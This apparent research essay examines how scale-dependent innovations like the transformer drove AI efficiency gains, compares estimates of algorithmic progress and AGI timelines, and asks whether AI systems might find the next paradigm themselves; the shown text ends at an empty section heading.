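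The totals could be far off. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents is 25 per cent larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the curves still match the smallest measured runs. Developers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. But the exact total matters less here than the finding that the two scale-dependent changes provide most of the gain, which held under every variation the team tried.

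These exponents also give a rough estimate of how much the transformer sped up progress. If compute grows fourfold a year, the avoidable loss falls by about 9 per cent a year for an LSTM and 12 per cent for a transformer, so the transformer made this kind of progress about 40 per cent faster for the same growth in compute. Alexander's account leaves out this speedup, though it was modest and would not have looked like an explosion to people using the models in 2018.

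### A shift that looks minor until someone scales it

Someone who tested a transformer in one small experiment could have concluded that it was a useful improvement, equivalent to perhaps six times as much compute. That result alone would not have shown that the improvement might be equivalent to hundreds of times as much compute a few years later. To see that, a researcher would have had to compare results at several scales and notice that the gap kept widening.

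Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that scale-dependent algorithms get easier to find as compute grows. If nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, even a clumsy version built that year would beat an LSTM by an obvious margin. Some methods might even do worse than today's in small tests but better in large ones, so only a developer with a lot of compute could discover them.

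Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good in small tests and then fail at large scale, according to Epoch AI. A method can also fail on a small model and work on a larger one. Training GPT-2 to reason by RL, for example, would probably have been a waste of time, because it would hardly ever have earned a reward.

Scale dependence also makes it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving. Using figures from the first version of Gundlach's paper, Forethought compares two hypothetical developers between 2017 and 2025. One keeps buying more chips at the rate the field did, and its efficiency improves 21,400-fold. The other uses 10¹⁸ FLOP for every training run, and its efficiency improves only 155-fold, nearly all of it from switching to the transformer, with small improvements in the years after.

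Even the first developer's progress depends on the comparison. Measured against LSTMs, a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers becomes about 63 per cent more efficient each year. Measured against ordinary transformers of the same size, by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, it stays twice as efficient and doesn't improve at all. (Some later work suggests that the advantage of mixture-of-experts also grows with scale, and that it could be 7-fold or even 20-fold in large runs.)

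A steady yearly trend in efficiency can come from very uneven progress. Researchers may have made one or two large discoveries whose efficiency gains grew steadily as compute budgets rose. If so, the trend could flatten when growth in compute slows, unless somebody makes another discovery of the same kind.

### Why newer estimates are higher

Several newer estimates put the yearly gain well above threefold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single scale of ability, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that

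ability = *k* × log(compute) + *b*,

where *k* is how much a model gains from more compute and *b* is the quality of its algorithms and data. To find *k*, they used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, since each generation came in several sizes with the same training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

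The result depends heavily on the choice of LLaMA models. The second generation alone gives fourfold a year, and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20-fold. The method also treats *k* as fixed, but a scale-dependent innovation changes it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, gives an even higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The analysis estimates how quickly developers catch up with an ability after somebody has first reached it. For each level of ability, it draws a line through the models that set a new record for low training compute between 2023 and 2025. Training compute falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines.

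Those lines are based on very few models, and some give absurd results, including a 30,000-fold gain per year. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and perhaps a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two would imply a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold, in a year. The method also selects the model with the lowest compute at each performance level, so one underestimate can determine the trend. Newer models have had more training for the kinds of task in the tests, and reasoning models do more of their computing when they answer, which isn't included in training compute.

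Catching up is also easier than going first, because a developer can use a larger model's answers to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability with 3 per cent of its training compute. But distillation requires that someone has already trained the larger model. Even if MIRI's figure is right, it is better evidence of how fast abilities spread to other developers than of how fast the best models improve.

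Patel and a co-author tested how much of the gain comes from data in an experiment that Dwarkesh Podcast published in September 2026. They collected a public model recipe and a public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on many combinations of the two, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for six years of better model design.

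| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small models' scores on easy tests, 2019–25 | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extrapolated from small experiments | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined test scores of leading models | 6-fold |
| MIRI | Least compute needed to match an earlier model | 16- to 60-fold |

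Anson Ho, who led two of these studies, now guesses that efficiency grows about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He is suspicious of his own estimate because it implies that DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their algorithms don't look that different. He has also accepted a criticism of his 2024 paper, which assumed that all labs had equally good algorithms at any given time. Correcting that could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

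Byrnes thinks the phrase "algorithmic progress" is part of the problem. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he notes that three well-known estimates of three- to fourfold improvement a year describe different things, although they seem to confirm one another. The first concerns the compute needed to reach a given loss. The second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about everything that makes training more effective. The third concerns the cost of running a finished model, which Byrnes thinks has fallen mostly because of distillation.

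He separates better learning algorithms from better data, techniques for handling long texts, and work that makes the software run well on particular chips. He also treats reasoning and human feedback separately, because they give models new abilities, which "efficiency" hardly describes. He guesses that, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year.

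The chip-related work is easy to count twice. A lab might run its chips at 60 per cent of their full speed, then buy many more and see that figure drop to 40 per cent because the chips spend time waiting for one another. If its engineers get the figure back up to 60 per cent, they might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But the lab would only be using more chips as efficiently as before, so multiplying the gain by the growth in chips would overstate its progress.

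Byrnes checks his breakdown against nanochat, a small model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests the reduction could be 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data). He chose these numbers to fit the total and says he has never trained an LLM. Still, his factors for algorithms and data are fairly close to those Patel later found by experiment.

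That experiment also partly supports Alexander's view. Patel and his co-author think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable, rather than because they saved compute. Very large training runs tend to break down, run out of memory or become too slow, and much of the research on models has gone into preventing this. An efficiency estimate would leave out most of that work, although scaling could not have continued without it.

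### The speed-up of 2024

Reasoning models are the most recent case and the best evidence that a change of method can come with faster progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the combined scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Ho and colleagues found that the scores of leading models began rising faster in April 2024, going from 0.35 units a year to 0.69, or 1.95 times as fast.

Their method also raises many false alarms. On simulated data with no speed-up, it reported one 38 per cent of the time on average. The estimated date is slightly early, since OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model until September 2024, but the estimate could easily be off by a few months. A separate measure shows a similar change. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long they take a person. That length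 had been doubling about every seven months, and in 2024 it began to double about every four.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later results. It used the capabilities index, METR's measure, a combination of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply.

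WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted its results best. There was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed. But labs have not concentrated their RL on tasks like WeirdML's, which allow only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. The other three measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and RL works best. The field as a whole may therefore have sped up much less than those scores suggest.

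A steeper line could also come from labs making the same change at different times. For example, three labs' models might each improve by 8 points a year, plus a one-time gain of 8 points when the lab starts training models to reason. If one lab starts in January, another in June and the third in December, their average score would rise by 16 points that year, even though no lab's long-run speed has changed. The next year, the average would rise by 8 again.

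This can't easily explain why the trend among reasoning models alone is steeper, since those models have already made the switch. A second compute overhang might explain it. Labs at first used only a small part of their training compute for RL, so they could increase RL compute tenfold without buying ten times as many chips, much as deep-learning researchers could after 2010. This growth has to slow once RL takes up a large share of the total. If the speed-up came mostly from the overhang, progress on mathematics and programming should fall back towards the growth rate of compute. If reasoning instead made every later increase in compute more valuable, as the transformer seems to have done, the steeper trend should last.

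## How soon another shift could come, and how short timelines change the odds

Since 2010, AI has had one full paradigm shift, deep learning, and one borderline case, the transformer. That is very little to extrapolate from, but Alexander gives estimates in his May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten. He puts the chance that somebody will develop a method as revolutionary as LLMs within three years at 25 per cent, and gives the same chance for one as revolutionary as deep learning within five. He argues that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should therefore take seriously the possibility that it arrives around 2030.

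### The base rate

Alexander relies on Lindy's law, which applies to things that don't wear out, such as technologies. The longer they have been around, the longer they tend to remain. His numbers match a formula that the astrophysicist Richard Gott published in 1993.

Suppose a method will lead the field for *L* years in total, and today is a random moment in that period. The fraction of the period that has already passed, *u*, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If *T* years have passed so far, *L* = *T*/*u*. The method will last at least *t* more years if *T*/*u* is at least *T* + *t*, or in other words if *u* is no more than *T*/(*T* + *t*). Since every value of *u* is equally likely, the chance of that is

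P(at least *t* more years) = *T*/(*T* + *t*).

This equals one half when *t* = *T*, so the median wait for a replacement is as long as the method has already lasted. The 25th percentile is *T*/3, and the 75th is 3*T*. Gott's best-known example was the Berlin Wall, which he saw in 1969, when it was eight years old. By the formula, it had a 50% chance of lasting another 2.7 to 24 years, and it fell 20 years later.

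In 2026 the transformer is nine years old, so the median wait is nine years and the 25th percentile is three. Alexander dates deep learning from 2010, which gives a median of 16 years and a 25th percentile of a little over five. Other starting dates are just as defensible.

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | 25th percentile | Median wait | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer training, 2006 | 20 years | 6.7 years | 20 years | 20% |
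| Alexander's date for deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 24% |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 years | 4.7 years | 14 years | 26% |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 years | 1.3 years | 4 years | 56% |

The start date chosen for deep learning hardly changes the odds of another shift in the next five years, but the one chosen for LLMs matters a lot. Dating LLMs from ChatGPT instead of the transformer shortens the median wait by more than half.

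The formula also moves the median date two years later for each year without a replacement for the transformer. If nothing replaces it by the end of 2027, it will be ten years old and the median date will move from 2035 to 2037.

### Problems with the rule

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks Gott's formula has no general justification, and in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) he argues that both of the usual ways to derive it are flawed. An earlier paper of his, also called *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, explains that if someone already knows roughly how long a thing should last, learning its age only rules out the lifetimes shorter than that age and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Gott's formula would instead give a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180. The formula makes sense only for things with no natural time scale.

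It is hard to say whether AI methods have a typical lifespan. The older claim that the field changes its focus about every ten years was based on only a handful of cases, and deep learning has already lasted longer than that. The claim is therefore weak evidence that deep learning is overdue for replacement.

Lindy's law can also mean different things. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from alien technology might last, starts from the assumption that the *average* remaining lifetime is *a* times the current age. Lifetimes must then follow a power law with a thinner tail than Gott's, and the chance of at least *t* more years becomes

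(*T*/(*T* + *t*))^(1 + 1/*a*).

If *a* is 1, the transformer has nine years left on average, but the median is only 3.7 years and the 25th percentile is 1.4. "Nine more years" can therefore mean an even chance of a shift by 2035 if nine is the median, or by about 2030 if it is the average.

Both versions count calendar years, although discoveries depend on how much research people do. Alexander expects that in most fields, growth in the number of researchers roughly offsets the easy ideas running out. In AI, the number of researchers has grown unusually fast and AI systems are starting to contribute to the research, so he treats his estimate as an upper bound on the wait.

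Adjusting for growth in research effort could shorten the expected wait considerably. If effort grows by 20 per cent a year, an illustrative figure, then applying Gott's formula to total effort since the last shift instead of to years cuts the median wait from 9 years to 3.2 for a successor to the transformer, and from 16 years to 3.7 for a successor to deep learning. This assumes that new ideas haven't become harder to find. It also assumes that the extra researchers are looking for a new method, but most of them are working on LLMs.

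With this much room for choice, Alexander's estimate is mainly useful as a decent reason to doubt anyone who is sure that the next shift is decades away, or that it will come by 2030. It is too imprecise to show whether the chance over the next five years is 15 or 40 per cent.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

In June 2025, Byrnes guessed that another shift would come in 5 to 25 years, or roughly 2030 to 2050, though he says in *Foom & Doom 1* that neither he nor anyone else really knows. He doubts it will happen in under five years, judging by the state of the research and its recent pace. But he won't rule out 2030, because LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. Alexander's method, with deep learning dated from 2010, is much less definite. It gives about a 24 per cent chance of a shift within 5 years, 37 per cent between 5 and 25 years from now, and 39 per cent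 after that.

The people working on alternatives don't promise quick results either. LeCun said in 2024 that his research plan would take at least a decade, and probably much longer, to reach human-level AI. Sutton gave a 25 per cent chance that researchers would understand intelligence, though not necessarily build it, by 2030.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought in 2022 that deep learning was about one transformer-sized shift away from human-level AGI. He expected that a model that improved on the latest ones as much as they had improved on pre-transformer models would be at least as capable as a person. He thought this shift would come well before scaling alone could produce human-level AGI. The transformer had arrived about five years after deep learning took off, and another five years had since passed, so the next shift seemed due. He said that if it didn't come within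 another one or two years, he would expect it to take much longer.

Four years later, the leading models are still transformers, so extrapolating from a single gap gave the wrong date. Developers also found a way to keep improving the existing method, using RL. Wentworth may still be right about which comes first, but by his own reasoning the shift now looks further away than it did in 2022.

Barnett's Metaculus question, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, had a median answer of 95 per cent and a mean of about 85 per cent from 267 forecasters around October 2024. Manifold's play-money market, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, stood at only 44 per cent in February 2026. It counts a model as a transformer if the model uses attention, the transformer's way of letting each part of a text draw on the other parts, for more than half of that work.

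The two groups are different, but their answers are compatible. Both expect AGI to use deep learning, and they are unsure whether the transformer will last that long. A much smaller market, Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?*, offers more options. In May 2026 its few traders gave 50 per cent to breakthroughs that build on transformers, 38 per cent to a paradigm shift such as JEPA, and 7 per cent to transformers being enough as they are. The most popular option is close to the view of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who expects AGI to need one or two more breakthroughs, with large models as a key component. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as betting on a bigger change, a new architecture that will improve on transformers as much as they improved on LSTMs.

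These percentages for the first AGI are only a rough indication of opinion, since forecasters can disagree widely even about something less than a year away. In another Metaculus question, Aldred and Lifland asked whether transformers would still lead on most language tests on 1 January 2027. The forecast rose from 72 per cent in October 2024 to 98 per cent a year later. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, which concerns a bet between two researchers on almost the same question, stood 34 points lower, at 64 per cent, in April 2026.

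### From discovery to effect

A new method takes time to have an effect, but Alexander expects existing data centres to shorten the wait. They would have saved roughly the first three of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT. The larger model in the original transformer paper took about 2.3×10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and GPT-3, in 2020, took about 3.1×10²³, more than 13,000 times as much. A lab with today's chips could make that jump in a single training run. But another two and a half years passed before ChatGPT. OpenAI spent much of that time learning to make such a model useful by finetuning it on example answers and human feedback, work that more chips would not have replaced.

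Byrnes thinks other delays have shrunk as well. In 2018, far fewer people knew how to train a model across thousands of chips, and the software was much cruder. Some of today's expertise and software would help with any method that needs a lot of computing, though nobody knows how much would suit a method very different from deep learning.

In October 2025 Byrnes argued with a critic of short timelines, who thought a new method was extremely unlikely to get from conception to a working AGI within seven years, even if somebody discovered it soon. Byrnes replied that LLMs had made progress over seven years that would have sounded ridiculous as a prediction in 2018. That year they were the subject of a paper or two, and the best AI could not pass a science test for 13-year-olds. Seven years later there were 40,000 papers about LLMs, and LLMs could solve new problems from the International Mathematical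 Olympiad.

The critic answered that LLMs still weren't AGI after those seven years. If they needed another two to seven years to get there, as many believers in short timelines thought, the total would be 9 to 14 years. The estimate also depends heavily on the starting point, since about four decades separate early work on backpropagation from AlexNet.

Byrnes and his critic were partly counting from different moments. Byrnes agrees that a method takes much longer than seven years to go from its first obscure paper to superintelligence, but he starts counting after its last obscure paper, when people finally notice that it works. Somebody may have published the first one ten years ago. He thought a 50 per cent chance of seven years or less was a reasonable place to start, though he said he would hardly have objected if the critic had put the chance below 20 per cent.

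In an early case, a successor to the transformer would arrive in three years, which is Alexander's 25th percentile. Its main effects would then come in about 2031 with a two-year delay, or about 2036 with a seven-year delay. The shorter delay is more plausible than it was in 2018 because LeCun's, Silver's and Sutskever's companies already have enough money to begin scaling a method that works.

### Why short timelines make a shift less likely to come first

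If AGI is close, a new method has less time to get there first. A simple model makes the effect easier to see. Suppose the chance of a paradigm shift is always *h* per year, and the chance that present methods reach AGI is always *g* per year. In any short period, the two chances are in the ratio *h* to *g*, so whenever one of the events finally happens, the probability that it is the shift is

*h*/(*h* + *g*).

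A median wait of *M* years corresponds to a yearly rate of ln 2/*M*, or about 0.693/*M*. The rate used here for the shift is *h* = 1/15, which means a median wait of about ten years. This is close to 1/16, the starting rate that Gott's formula gives for deep learning since 2010.

| Median wait for AGI by present methods | *g* | Chance that a shift comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.231 | 22% |
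| 5 years | 0.139 | 32% |
| 8 years | 0.087 | 43% |
| 15 years | 0.046 | 59% |
| 24 years | 0.029 | 70% |

These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured either rate. But they show how two people can agree about how hard it is to find a new method and disagree about whether one will arrive before AGI. Someone with a three-year timeline may doubt that it will simply because there is less time to find one, and not because they are more impressed by LLMs' design.

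### Where the calculation breaks down

The rates probably won't stay constant. If the chance of a shift falls over time as it does in Gott's formula, with *T* = 16, the table's 22 per cent falls to 18 and its 59 per cent to 46. The rate for present methods could fall too, because spending on chips can't keep growing at its current pace for long. If that rate starts at the rate for a three-year median and drops to a tenth of that after five years, the chance that a shift comes first rises from 22 to 34 per cent.

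A more serious problem is that the two rates are linked. More money, more researchers and better AI assistants could speed up both work on LLMs and the search for a replacement. If both rates triple in the row with a 15-year median, the median for AGI by present methods falls to five years, but the chance that a shift comes first stays at 59 per cent because the ratio of the rates hasn't changed. The table gives 32 per cent for the same five-year median. Shorter timelines lower the odds of a shift coming first only if progress with present methods speeds up more than the search for a replacement.

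On the other hand, if labs neglect new paradigms while LLMs keep improving, as Alexander expects, a year of strong LLM progress lowers the chance of a shift, and the table understates the effect of short timelines. The new companies with billions of dollars to spend on alternatives weaken this argument, but they still have far less compute than the leading labs.

The model also treats AGI and the shift as separate events, either of which could come first, although a shift could be what produces AGI. Byrnes thinks LLMs will never reach AGI, so for him *g* is zero and a shift is certain to come first, whether AGI is 5 years away or 25. Wentworth's shorter timelines in 2022 also depended on a shift. Forecasters who give a date for AGI usually mean AGI by any method, so their medians can't be used directly in the table.

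If any shift leads to AGI almost at once, a forecaster's median reflects both routes together, so ln 2/*M* equals *h* + *g*. With *h* still at 1/15, an eight-year median for AGI of any kind gives a 77 per cent chance that the shift comes first, compared with 43 per cent in the table. A 15-year median is impossible at that rate, because shifts alone would put the median below 15 years. A forecaster with a 15-year median must therefore believe that shifts are rarer than one in 15 years.

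### Timelines in late 2026

Published forecasts now range from next year to the middle of the century, partly because they are about different things. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that this prediction doesn't define AGI, so it will be hard to score. Benaich's report rated two of its ten predictions from the previous year as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

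The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses a narrower milestone, the "automated coder". This is an AI so good at programming that the leading lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's leader, moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecasts slightly earlier again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

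Their simplest method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at the labs. Kokotajlo's central guess is that they work twice as fast with AI as without it. The gain is this speedup minus 1, and they assume it doubles every five months until programmers work 20 times as fast, his estimate for an automated coder. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

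The starting figure is very uncertain. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave a fourfold speed-up, but employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who rely on AI were less likely to take part. If the true figure were 1.04, the same calculation would give a date of about April 2030. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, thought the full model was too confident, and lowered its chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent.

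According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, AI has progressed at about 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in *AI 2027*. The group's forecasts assume that developers go as fast as they technically can. A government or lab that slowed the largest training runs would push the forecast dates back, but small-scale research on other methods might continue. A deliberate slowdown could therefore make it more likely that a new method comes first.

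In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045.

The latest dates come from a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039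 and 75 per cent by 2065, and the superforecasters' median is 2047. Once the 80 per cent is factored in, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2039 is about 20 per cent.

These panels have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress. The experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80 per cent reliability. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters had underestimated the last 18 months of progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium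 Prize Problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

These misses are a good reason to move the 2050 median earlier, but not all the way to 2028. They were mostly about benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The panel's definition also covers every non-physical occupation, so an automated coder could arrive in 2028 without meeting it.

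### Planning for each case

Someone who expects LLMs to reach AGI by about 2029 should plan mainly around LLMs, because researchers can study these systems now and there may not be time to prepare for anything else. But even then, the illustrative chance of another paradigm shift before AGI is about one in five. That is high enough to justify some work on other kinds of AI, especially since relatively few safety researchers do any.

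If AGI by present methods is about eight years away, the odds that another paradigm shift comes first are close to even. A plan that works only for LLMs and a plan that ignores them would then each have a nearly even chance of failing. Tests of what an AI can do and research on systems that keep learning after release would be useful whether or not the shift comes first.

With a median near 2050, a new method probably comes first, and much of today's detailed work on LLMs may not apply to it. Planners would have more time, and they might get several years' warning if the new method spreads as slowly as transformers did, but they shouldn't count on it, because the data centres that had to be built for transformers now exist.

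If a new method is itself the route to AGI, slow progress in LLMs would be weak evidence of how much time is left, which makes this the hardest case to plan for. Alexander gives a 25 per cent chance of a shift within three to five years, about the same period in which many people expect LLMs to reach AGI, so doubts about LLMs don't justify waiting. Byrnes thinks it makes little practical difference whether superintelligence is 5 or 25 years away. People routinely plan 25 years ahead for retirement, infrastructure and climate change, and he would start work on the safety of brain-like AI now in either case.

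## Whether AI systems will find the next method themselves

Forecasts of the next paradigm shift mostly assume that people will find the new method. But LLMs already do part of the research at the leading labs, and they might discover their own successor. The shift would then be one step in research that AI already runs, and its date would depend mainly on how quickly LLMs get better at research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better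 AI systems.)

If they are right, the limits of LLMs matter less, because an LLM that could never become superintelligent might still be good enough at research to find a method that could produce superintelligence.

Byrnes expects much less. He regards LLMs as tools for researchers, like the research software that came before them. Such tools can speed up the work around an idea without supplying the idea. If a fraction *f* of a project becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes

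1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

times faster. If AI makes half of the work ten times faster, the project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time at all, it would go only twice as fast. On Byrnes's view, having the right idea is in the half that stays slow.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes's example of a hard insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. In November 2026, seventeen months after Byrnes gave this example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.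 There is still no version that people can read. Alpöge tried to produce one, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026).

The example therefore no longer supports Byrnes, and Claude did more than ordinary research software. Alpöge says he began in an easier area of mathematics, then steered the search to one where he thought two ideas could combine. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). So an LLM can supply part of an insight that people had missed for 167 years, at least when a mathematician chooses where to look.

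It is less clear that an LLM could find a new learning algorithm in the same way. Riemann's conjecture is a precise statement, so everyone knew what would count as a proof, and Lean could check every step. Nobody can specify in advance what a brain-like algorithm must do at each step, so researchers have to train a candidate and see how well it performs. Small tests can mislead them because some methods, like the transformer, show most of their advantage only at scale.

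Machine learning does have numerical scores, though, and an AI can run many tests. If Byrnes is right that the new method needs only about ten H100s for 23 days, a lab with 100,000 H100s could try 10,000 candidates at once, which makes an automated search look easier. But he also expects partial versions of the method to do worse than LLMs. If so, the scores would give an AI little guidance until it had almost found the full method.

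### New concepts and refinements

The NanoGPT speedrun helps show what kinds of ideas AI has contributed so far. It is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. METR (2026) classified all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, which together cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

Most of the gain came from fairly ordinary ideas. Changes that METR rated shallow or moderate, such as switching to a newly released software library, made training about 21 times faster. Techniques that contributors took directly from papers or libraries made it 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work 3.0 times, and ideas invented during the speedrun only 1.6 times. But developers later used one of those inventions, a rule called Muon for adjusting a model's weights, to train much larger models, including Kimi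 K2.

Four of the records credit an AI agent, always together with a person. The agents improved how the chips used memory, for example, or combined separate steps of a calculation. One agent, Station, noticed that the software had been ignoring a setting for months without anyone else realizing. METR rated all four contributions shallow or moderate and found that they applied or adapted existing ideas.

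This is what we would expect if Byrnes is right, but it is weak evidence for that view. Four randomly chosen recent human records could easily look the same. The agents' developers didn't disclose how much compute they used, and METR couldn't tell how many attempts had failed or how much people had guided the agents.

Failed attempts are a large part of the work for people too. METR later estimated that contributors spent about 16 hours for each 1 per cent of speed-up, mostly on ideas that didn't work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. By then the total speed-up was 33-fold, or about 350 steps of 1 per cent. At that rate, it took roughly 5,600 hours, about three years of full-time work for one person. An AI that could try bad ideas quickly would save a lot of this time, even if it had no deep ideas of its own.

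The company Prime Intellect tested this on a version of the speedrun in which contestants mainly change the rule for adjusting the weights and try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2 per cent fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

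The lead didn't last. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models on the same task, and the best of them, Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726 steps in just under nine days. That closed 81.7 per cent of the gap to the human record, which implies that people had reached about 2,600 steps by then. Those people may have used AI, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate human work from AI work. Still, both the agents and the people were continuing to find improvements.

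Outside these competitions, the public record shows that AI has sped up some kinds of discovery much more than others. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for changes in how fast people report new results. OpenSSL, a widely used security library, had 6 disclosed vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics probably sped up too. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven series on algorithms and optimisation, including the NanoGPT speedrun and the strength of the chess program Stockfish.

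Labs may be keeping their best algorithms secret, and Anthropic has limited how much the public version of Fable 5 helps with developing frontier LLMs. The internal gains that labs have announced are useful but modest. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve sped up one calculation in Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut training time by 1 per cent. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* concludes that it cannot yet, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

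But AI doesn't need new concepts to speed up LLM development. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) cite Greenblatt's point that many past improvements in training data look like work that automated researchers could do by experiment. Such researchers could train models on different selections of text and keep whichever worked best. In Patel and Han's tests, better data produced more of the efficiency gain than better model design, so progress could become much faster this way while the basic method stayed the same.

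That would make a paradigm shift less likely to come before AGI. In the simple model of two competing rates, if the median wait for AGI by present methods is 15 years, the shift has a 59 per cent chance of coming first. If AI tripled the rate of reaching AGI by present methods but raised the rate of finding a new method only 1.5 times, that chance would fall to 42 per cent.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

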